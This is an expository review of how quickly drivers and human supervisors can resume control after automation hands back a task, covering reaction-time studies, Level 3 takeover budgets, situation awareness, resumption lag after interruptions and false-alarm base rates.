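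Better designs remove some of these problems. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* describes a test in which unsuspecting people drove their own cars on real roads for some time before a barrel rolled toward the road about 3.4 seconds ahead of them. The median time to brake was 1.46 seconds, according to Herrstedt, well above the 1.1 seconds that Olson and Sivak found with a similar amount of time to spare. The clock started when the barrel became visible, so the result includes the time to notice it. The median covers only the drivers who braked, about half of the 116, because the others steered around the barrel.

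Triggs and Harris, in *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli* (1982), objected that most studies used people who had been told what to expect, and timed drivers who did not know they were being watched. According to Herrstedt, these drivers took an average of 0.92 seconds to respond when the car ahead braked and 1.18 seconds at a railroad crossing signal. When drivers saw the cables of a police speed check across the road, those going at least 120 kilometers per hour averaged 1.49 seconds, and those going 112 or less averaged 1.91. At two of the four speed-check sites, 15 percent of drivers took longer than 3.6 seconds.

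These drivers were nearly as fast as experimental participants when they had to act soon, but much slower when they could wait. So no single correction factor can turn a laboratory time into a realistic one. The laboratory time is most useful as a minimum for an attentive person. A designer needs field data from situations of similar urgency to know how much to add to it.

### Test drivers in automated cars

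Road tests of automated cars seem to contradict the idea that experiments make people look fast. California requires companies to report disengagements, when control passes from the software to the test driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 such takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The average for 520 takeover cases in published research was 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between real cars and simulators.

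The people in the cars also differed. Companies train their test drivers to take over and pay them to watch the road and expect the software to fail, so for them a disengagement is closer to Green's expected event than to a surprise.

The two sets of times may also measure different things. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, under the California rule the time runs from the alert until the driver assumes manual control, which leaves out the time it takes to perceive the danger itself. A driver can assume control by taking hold of the wheel, whereas Liang and colleagues measure until the first deliberate steering or braking. The manufacturers' times differ nearly fourfold, which suggests that they did not all measure the same thing or that their drivers worked under very different conditions.

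Averages also hide the slow responses here. At Mercedes-Benz, 487 takeovers after system failures averaged 0.84 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.90. Since no time can be below zero, a spread that wide means some takeovers took several times the average. The analysis also omits most disengagements. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counts 5,326 reports from 11 companies by January 2017, almost five times the number of takeovers Favarò and colleagues timed.

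The owner of an automated car may have no training, have no particular reason to expect a failure, and be watching a video when the alert sounds. Unlike a test driver, who already knows what the traffic is doing, the owner has to look up and work it out before steering or braking.

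## Takeover requests in automated driving

A takeover request is an automated car's signal that the driver must resume control, usually a sound and a message on the display. The car's level of automation determines whether drivers get a request and what they are allowed to be doing when it comes.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself on all roads). Three of these levels matter for takeovers.

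| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the automation reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver must step in at once, often without a request |
| 3 | The car | The car issues a takeover request and the driver must respond |
| 4 | The car | The car stops in a safe place if nobody takes over |

The driver of a Level 3 car is allowed to look away from the road but must still be able to take over safely. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, call this a paradox. They add that Level 2 and Level 3 systems may differ only in who accepts responsibility, with no noticeable difference in technology.

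### The steps of a takeover

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, describe three processes that start together when the request sounds:

- *Physical*: the driver puts their hands back on the wheel and their feet on the pedals.
- *Visual*: the driver looks up at the road ahead and then scans the surroundings.
- *Cognitive*: the driver works out what is happening and chooses an action.

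The slowest of these usually sets the takeover time. A driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first action, the driver watches its effect and corrects it.

Many researchers measure takeover time until the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can take over within the time budget and still crash, because steering around an obstacle also takes time.

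Some takeover requests come too late for anyone to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their automation. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Green estimates that even drivers who are waiting for a signal take 0.7 seconds to brake.

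### The average takeover time and what changes it

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds.

This is an average of 520 averages, each from one group of people in one experimental condition, such as reading a text when a sound gives 7 seconds' warning. The 520 "takeover cases" that Liang and colleagues compared with California's road tests are these group averages, not single takeovers. The group averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the averages vary between conditions, not how much drivers differ within one, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many drivers would need more than, say, 7 seconds.

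The shortest and longest response times came from very different tasks. In one experiment, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions that differed in only one respect within the same experiment. These comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect.

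| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with nothing else to do | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of none | +0.29 s | Six or more |
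| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The effects based on five or fewer studies are less certain. The statistical test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a significant result with so few studies, however large the effect.

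A sound or vibration probably helps so much because a driver looking elsewhere can miss a visual message. The gain is far larger than the roughly 40 milliseconds by which people react faster to sound than to light in the laboratory. Handheld devices slow the response mostly because drivers have to move their hands back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the request.

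Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the takeover time rather than adding a fixed amount. In the baseline case, a Level 3 driver doing a hands-free visual task hears an alert for an urgent situation and takes over after 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and low urgency multiplies it by 1.59. With both, the predicted time is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59, or about 4.3 seconds.

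People respond one second faster at their second takeover, which also lowers the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too short an estimate for someone whose own car issues a request for the first time in months.

### Why drivers with more time take longer

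Liang and colleagues list experiments that tested several time budgets. In most of them, drivers who had more time used more of it.

| Time budgets tested | Average takeover times |
|---|---|
| 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |
| 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |

Takeover times vary much more when there is no urgency. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people used a simulator at 70 miles per hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening.

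Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with Summala's distinction between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they have reason to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over.

The findings on age fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time in six comparisons of younger and older groups, one of them with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people should be slower if takeover time mainly measured physical ability. The researchers suggest that older drivers are more cautious, take over promptly even when they don't have to, and may become less absorbed in other tasks.

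A measured takeover time depends on both how fast drivers can respond and how motivated they are to respond quickly. If drivers average 3 seconds when they have 15 seconds to take over, some of them could have been faster. When they have only 3 seconds, an average of 2 seconds does not show that 2 seconds is enough to take over well.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise against making a short average takeover time a design goal. They prefer to give drivers more time, using sensors with a longer range or warnings from other vehicles. Providing that time with sensors alone is demanding at highway speed. At 120 kilometers per hour, a car's sensors would have to recognize a stationary obstacle 233 meters away to give the driver 7 seconds, and 333 meters away to give 10.

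### How many drivers need more than 7 seconds

Many experimenters use a time budget of 7 seconds. To find out how many drivers would need longer, a designer has to know how much drivers differ in the same situation. Liang and colleagues report that in Körber et al. (2016), young drivers with no other task in medium traffic took an average of 3.32 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. The standard deviation is close to the 1.45 seconds above only by coincidence, since it measures differences between takeovers in one condition.

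Suppose these times follow a log-normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation then determine its two parameters:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.44 / 3.32)²) = 0.172, so σ = 0.415

μ = ln(3.32) − σ²/2 = 1.114

A given share of drivers takes over within a time of exp(μ + *z*σ), where *z* is 0 for 50 percent of drivers, 1.645 for 95 percent and 2.326 for 99 percent.

| Share of drivers | Takeover within |
|---|---|
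| 50% | 3.0 s |
| 95% | 6.0 s |
| 99% | 8.0 s |

About 2 percent of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put that share at 0.5 percent, so a designer who ignored the skew would expect about a quarter as many late takeovers.

The log-normal curve is an assumption. Several studies found right-skewed takeover times, but Körber's drivers had a budget of 7 seconds, so the part of the curve beyond 7 seconds is an extrapolation. The curve also describes people who were awake and had nothing else to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may depend on far more extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their averages cannot show what time budget is safe.

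The same curve shows how a short budget can lower the average response time without making anyone faster, because the average leaves out drivers who do not respond before the collision. If Körber's drivers had been given 5 seconds and had behaved the same way, the slowest 12 percent would have been left out, and the average would have fallen from 3.3 seconds to 2.9. Some of the apparent effect of short budgets on speed may come from leaving out these drivers.

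### Fast takeovers and safe takeovers

Crash rates are better evidence of whether a time budget is long enough, but researchers seldom report them. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies and found crash figures in only eight. Four of these had no crashes, and rates in the other four reached up to 60 percent, depending on the time budget, the driver's other task and where the driver was looking.

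The available figures suggest that crashes become rare somewhere between 2 and 10 seconds.

- With 2 seconds' warning of a lane closure on a curve, three of nine drivers in a Stanford University simulator hit the traffic cones. None of the 18 drivers who had 5 or 8 seconds did.
- With 7 seconds' warning of a crash ahead, 57 people at Delft University of Technology avoided a collision in all nine of their takeovers.
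- In an experiment by Wan and Wu with budgets of 3 to 60 seconds, the estimated probability of a crash leveled off near zero above 10 seconds.

These samples are too small to rule out a serious risk. If 15 percent of drivers would crash with 5 or 8 seconds' warning, a group of 18 would still have no crashes about one time in 20. The Stanford drivers also had no other task and mostly watched the road, whereas a Level 3 driver does not have to watch it.

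Crash rates can vary greatly with how drivers divide their gaze between the road and another task. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment that grouped drivers by this pattern. The high-risk group crashed in 45.0 percent of cases and the low-risk group in 15.2 percent.

Drivers who have less time respond faster but more roughly. In *PADA-AD Test*, researchers gave a new group of 20 people 5.5 seconds to take over instead of 8, and they reacted faster and more strongly and were even more inclined to brake first. Hard braking may avoid the obstacle but still cause a collision with the car behind. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people take over fastest when they have the least time. Drivers also take longer to understand the traffic around them fully than to make their first input, so an early input may be a guess.

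### Whether a budget can be too long

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time is enough. They divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, and the buffer is the time left after that to complete the maneuver. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that earlier researchers had recommended. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, most of the budget.

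Liang and colleagues cite one study in which 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. If Körber's drivers in the example above also need 4 seconds after their first input, a 10-second budget would be enough for 95 percent of them and a 12-second budget for 99 percent. With a 7-second budget, about half of them would have less than 4 seconds left.

Liang and colleagues also claim that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Outcomes improve at first, because drivers have time to understand the situation and avoid harsh maneuvers. Beyond some point, outcomes slowly get worse, because the takeover becomes inefficient and a request that comes long before any visible problem may look like a false alarm. The curve is a qualitative sketch, and Liang and colleagues propose experiments to test it.

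The rising side of the curve has good support, but the evidence for the falling side is weaker and mostly concerns comfort. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers were most satisfied with 7 seconds between the stages, and at 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Older participants in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. In Wan and Wu's experiment, crashes did not become more likely again, even with a budget of 60 seconds.

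Most experiments could not have found a decline. Nine of those that Liang and colleagues list compared several time budgets, and in six of the nine the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Liang and colleagues also combine comfort and safety in a single outcome, so where the curve peaks depends on how the two are weighted. The results for safety alone fit a curve that rises and then levels off.

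### Adaptive time budgets

If drivers and situations differ so much, a fixed time budget will be too short for some takeovers and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget. The car would use data such as hand position, gaze and traffic to predict how long the driver will take in the current situation, add a buffer, and issue the request that far in advance.

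In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested part of the idea in the Delft experiment. The 57 participants did a memory task while the simulated car drove itself at 100 kilometers per hour. The takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of the memory task. After each takeover, participants rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

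Drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input did best. They braked and steered more gently, kept a larger safety margin and felt safer than drivers with little time left. Participants generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who took over more slowly wanted more still. From these preferences, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule estimated the time budgets participants said they wanted with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget.

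The experiment is weak evidence for a particular buffer. Every request came 7 seconds ahead, so only drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had 5 to 6 seconds left. The good results may therefore come from quick, confident drivers and easy situations rather than the buffer. To tell which, researchers would have to give similar drivers different time budgets.

The fixed budget was also a weak baseline, because participants wanted more than 7 seconds and a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have matched their wishes better too. None of them experienced an adaptive budget. The adaptive rule also oddly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

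An adaptive budget can also be too short for the drivers it should help most. If the car predicts 3 seconds for a driver who then takes 7, that driver has 4 seconds less buffer than planned. To prevent this, a designer would have to predict a high percentile of the takeover time instead of the average, which would make the budget long for nearly everyone.

A car also cannot extend the time budget when it has no advance knowledge of the problem. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, limits the approach to planned takeovers, such as the end of a motorway section where the automation may operate, a construction zone or severe weather. Adaptive budgets therefore don't cover the situations that leave a person the least time to respond, such as an obstacle suddenly entering the lane. In those situations, the car has to brake or make some other emergency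 maneuver by itself.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, 10 seconds to take over, according to Liang, which matches the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems. S&P Global reports that in 2026 BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz is expected to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 program in 2025.

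The reported reasons are mainly commercial and legal. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. According to S&P Global, the systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometers per hour, on approved German motorways. The manufacturer is also liable while the car is driving itself.

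Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation and the system's value to customers. Manufacturers have to get approval state by state. The company's earlier system worked at up to 40 miles per hour in California and Nevada, and the company still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour.

Neither S&P Global nor WardsAuto lists slow or unsafe takeovers among the reasons. S&P Global does mention that customers were disappointed because the systems regularly switched themselves off, but that complaint is about how often drivers had to take over, not how long they took.

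Both companies are offering advanced Level 2 systems instead, and S&P Global expects Level 2 to spread much faster than Level 3 through 2030. Drivers of Level 2 cars must keep watching the road, so they should respond faster. But these cars do not always issue a takeover request, so drivers may have to notice a problem themselves.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. For 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over, they measured the safety margin as time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed.

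In 78.5 percent of these cases, the smallest margin was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the margin reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The automation therefore often switches off before the danger has peaked, and Wang and Zhou argue for continuing to assess the risk of a collision while the driver's braking takes effect. The lower margin does not mean that the drivers made matters worse, because the gap was already closing.

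## Regaining situation awareness after an interruption

A driver can take over a car before understanding the traffic around it. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after the takeover request, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and looked in a mirror after about 3 seconds. With takeover times averaging 2.72 seconds, many drivers probably steer or brake before they know what is beside or behind them.

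Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British trial of driverless cars, describes a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to a handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than when they had been driving themselves. The review attributes the difference to reduced situation awareness.

### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley treats these as three levels, each building on the one before.

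- *Perception*: a driver sees a car in the left mirror.
- *Comprehension*: the driver realizes that the car is going faster and is in the lane they want to enter.
- *Projection*: the driver expects the car to be alongside in about 5 seconds.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by blanking a simulator's screens partway through a task and asking participants what was on them. Lu and colleagues note that critics think this method relies too much on memory, but people with higher scores tend to perform better on the task.

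A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of the process because the machine was running it. According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, such a supervisor has difficulty detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. In the time-budget condition, the first difficulty lengthens *n*, the time to notice, and the second lengthens *u*, the time to understand.

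### How automation affects recovery from failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave operators a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, did part of the work. They varied how much control the operator kept. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness operators lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

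Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person watching a program choose a route doesn't have to think about information they would need to use if they were choosing the route themselves.

A meta-analysis published in *Human Factors* in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it always fell. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 both for situation awareness and for performance after the automation failed.

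| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation therefore tends to help with routine work but worsen recovery from a failure. The correlations measure how consistent these trends are, not how large, so they can't be used to calculate how many extra seconds recovery takes. Most of the experiments used students as participants.

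Five of the 11 studies found that situation awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999). In that experiment, people performed best when the machine carried out the chosen actions, but this arrangement also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

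The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments in which the more automated conditions not only analyzed information but also chose or recommended actions. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. This is sensible advice, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 correlation is based on little data.

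It is not clear whether having to watch the road keeps drivers of Level 2 cars engaged in driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and others did not.

### Resumption lag

Researchers who study interruptions usually measure resumption lag, which is simpler than situation awareness. It is the time from returning to an interrupted task to taking the first action on it.

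Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students plan attacks with simulated tanks, which required tracking fuel, ammunition and distances. The computer interrupted them 30 times per session, each time making them classify targets on a radar screen as friendly or hostile for 30 to 45 seconds. They took 3.8 seconds to make their first click after returning to the tanks, compared with an average of 1.9 seconds between clicks without an interruption.

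This measure has two limits when applied to supervisors. A click shows that the person has started again, but not that they understand the situation. The tank task also did not change during the interruption, whereas a refinery or a motorway keeps changing, so a returning supervisor has to remember what they were doing and find out what has happened since.

### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain the lag with a model called memory for goals. They developed it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver often has to set one goal aside to work on another. In the model, each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what the person does next. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simplified formula:

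activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the number of seconds since they first formed it. Activation rises when the person thinks about the goal and falls when they don't.

Suppose an operator forms the goal of closing a valve and calls it to mind 10 times in 4 seconds before the phone rings.

| Situation | *n* | *T* | Activation |
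|---|---|---|---|
| The interruption begins | 10 | 4 s | 1.61 |
| After 30 seconds on the phone | 10 | 34 s | 0.54 |
| After 60 seconds on the phone | 10 | 64 s | 0.22 |
| After 2 seconds of rehearsal and 30 seconds on the phone | 30 | 36 s | 1.61 |

Activation falls by 1.07 in the first half minute and by only 0.32 in the second. Trafton and colleagues recommend the simplified formula for periods of up to a few tens of seconds, so the value for 60 seconds is approximate. If the operator can call the goal to mind 10 times a second, as assumed in the last row (about once per processing cycle in the model), two seconds of rehearsal would be enough to make up for the whole interruption.

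When the call ends, the operator's goals from the call are more recent than the goal of dealing with the valve, and usually more active in memory. The operator therefore needs a cue, such as the valve's symbol on the screen, which makes the goals associated with it more active. Without one, the operator may have to work out from the display what needs doing, or may forget the valve.

### Longer and harder interruptions

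Early experiments found no effect from the length of an interruption. In 1989, for example, Gillie and Broadbent found that neither 30 seconds nor 2.75 minutes of arithmetic harmed performance on a computer game. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis suggest two reasons in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008). The early experiments measured performance on the whole task, which can hide a short delay when people resume it, and most of the forgetting may happen within the first 30 seconds of an interruption.

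Monk and colleagues measured resumption lag, the time people take to resume a task after an interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every 3 to 7 seconds the computer switched them to following a moving airplane symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, with interruptions of 3 to 13 seconds, the 12 participants took an average of 1.55 seconds to resume programming, compared with 0.95 seconds between uninterrupted clicks.

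The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues fitted a curve to the average lags:

resumption lag = 1.03 s + 0.19 s × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

| Length of interruption | Resumption lag on the fitted curve | First actions out of the person's usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.24 s | 2% |
| 13 s | 1.52 s | 5% |
| 23 s | 1.63 s | 9% |
| 58 s | 1.80 s | 10% |

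The lag began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, as the model predicts. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, used a different puzzle and also found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption.

People take only about half a second longer to resume after a 58-second interruption than after a 3-second one. The error rates in the last column may matter more to a supervisor. Monk and colleagues excluded out-of-order actions from the resumption lags, so the times cover only cases in which people found their place again. The error rates are rough because the study had only 11 participants.

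The third experiment varied what 36 students did during interruptions of 3 to 13 seconds. Those who looked at a blank screen took 1.32 seconds to resume, and those who followed the airplane took 1.61 seconds. A third group heard a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. They took 1.79 seconds, and 6 percent of their first actions were out of order, compared with 1 or 2 percent in the other groups. They probably had no chance to rehearse while judging the letters. Each extra second of interruption added 39 milliseconds to their resumption time, compared with 11 milliseconds for the blank-screen group.

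### Rebuilding a picture of traffic

Lu and colleagues measured awareness directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane highway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds. Afterwards, the viewers placed the cars on a map of the road and marked each as slower than, as fast as, or faster than their own car.

Viewers' judgments of how many cars there were improved with viewing time up to about 7 seconds, and their judgments of where the cars were improved up to about 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who has watched for 7 seconds may therefore know roughly where the other cars are without reaching Endsley's third level, which is predicting where they will be a few seconds later.

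Speed takes longer to judge because a viewer has to find a car first and then watch it move. The clips also made speed hard to judge because the other cars' speeds differed from the viewer's by at most 2.5 meters per second, and some by only half that. A car that is 1.25 meters per second faster gains 5 meters in 4 seconds. Drivers would probably notice sooner if a car were approaching at a much higher speed.

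In other respects, the test was easier than a real takeover. The viewers were 20 to 31 years old, paid attention from the first frame and did not have to drive. They also did not have to decide which cars mattered, although a real driver can often ignore some. People who felt they had enough time were not noticeably more accurate than those who did not, so feeling ready may be a poor sign that a driver is ready.

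Simulator experiments with hidden hazards give times in the same range. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues had drivers resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. In a separate experiment, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29 percent of such hazards with 4 seconds' notice and 47 percent with 6.

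Drivers take even longer to steer steadily again. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analyzed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. In one drive, the automation switched off after each six-minute stretch and came back on a minute later. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both drives, people took 35 to 40 seconds to settle into a steady position in the lane. They may have spent part of this time getting used to the steering again rather than regaining awareness.

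| What the driver or viewer can do | Approximate time | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Takeover request |
| Make a first deliberate input | 2.7 s | Takeover request or critical event |
| Judge how many cars are nearby | 7 s | Start of viewing |
| Detect a hidden hazard as well as a manual driver | 8 s | Return of control |
| Place the nearby cars | 12 s | Start of viewing |
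| Judge the cars' relative speeds | 20 s or more | Start of viewing |
| Keep a steady position in the lane | 35–40 s | Automation switching off |

These times come from experiments with different starting points, so they do not describe the progress of one driver. But the gap between the first input and the later steps is too large to be explained by the different starting points. With a time budget of 7 or 10 seconds, a driver has time to make the first input and form a rough picture of the traffic, but probably not to judge speed well.

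### Remedies with and without evidence

Trafton and colleagues tested whether a warning before an interruption helps. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory did the tank task while thinking aloud. Eight of them saw an alert 8 seconds before each interruption, and nine had no warning. The warned group prepared to resume the task in an average of 13.5 of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. Most often they decided what to do afterwards, such as reducing a tank's ammunition.

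In the first of three sessions, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about 4 seconds. It made no reliable difference in the later sessions, because the people without a warning had learned to resume faster. The warning also delayed the interruption by 8 seconds, which is longer than the time it saved. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of 1 or 2 seconds would work as well, but they did not test one. A warning suits interruptions that can wait, such as a phone call, better than an urgent alarm.

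Altmann and Trafton tested whether it helps to keep the main task visible during the warning. Half of their students could still see the tanks, while the others saw a blank screen. With 8 seconds' warning, those who could see the tanks resumed faster, but with 2 or 4 seconds there was no difference. The comparison across all warning lengths was inconclusive, so the experiments do not establish a minimum useful warning time.

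In another set of experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed faster if they had time to take in visual cues before an interruption, but more slowly if those cues had changed when they came back. Supervisors often return to a changed screen. A visible history of recent events could show them how it changed, and a short summary could point out what matters. None of these experiments tested either remedy, so the case for them rests on the memory model. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

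Brief periods of manual control have little direct support either. Merat and colleagues found that, after about the first 10 seconds, drivers whose automation switched off on schedule steered more steadily than drivers who got control back because they had been looking away. But they compared only the first handover in each drive, before repeated minutes of manual control could have had any effect. The steadier steering may therefore come from expecting the handover or from paying attention. Merat and colleagues do not consider regular handovers a practical way to keep drivers in the loop.

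Training may help people use the time they have. The RAC Foundation's *Introducing CHAT (CHeck, Assess and Takeover)* describes a routine from the University of Nottingham that teaches drivers to make checks before they take control. The lead researcher, Emily Shaw, reports that it improved drivers' behavior and their understanding of what the car can do. The checks take time, so they suit a planned handover better than an emergency.

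A person who supervises several software agents is interrupted every time they switch from one agent to another. The tank and video-recorder experiments probably underestimate how long the person needs to resume work, because each agent keeps working while the person attends to another, and the goal they remember may be out of date. The traffic clips are a closer comparison because viewers had to understand several things changing at once. Viewers needed 7 to 12 seconds to get the number and positions of a few cars right, and reading through what an agent has done is likely to take longer than finding a car.

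## False alarms and the loss of response

A supervisor begins to rebuild situation awareness only after deciding that an alert deserves attention. People who have seen many false alarms make that decision more slowly, and sometimes do nothing. False alarms are hard to avoid, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare.

### The arithmetic of rare events

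Suppose a detector gives an alarm in 99 percent of real cases (its sensitivity) and in 1 percent of harmless cases (its false-alarm rate). One case in 1,000 is real. In 100,000 cases, the detector produces these results:

| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 99 / 1,098, or about 9 percent. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent therefore means that 91 percent of the alarms are false. The general formula is

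positive predictive value = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *r* is the base rate, the share of cases that are real. Perfect sensitivity would add only one true alarm to the 99. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the positive predictive value to 17 percent, and half of the alarms would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1 percent.

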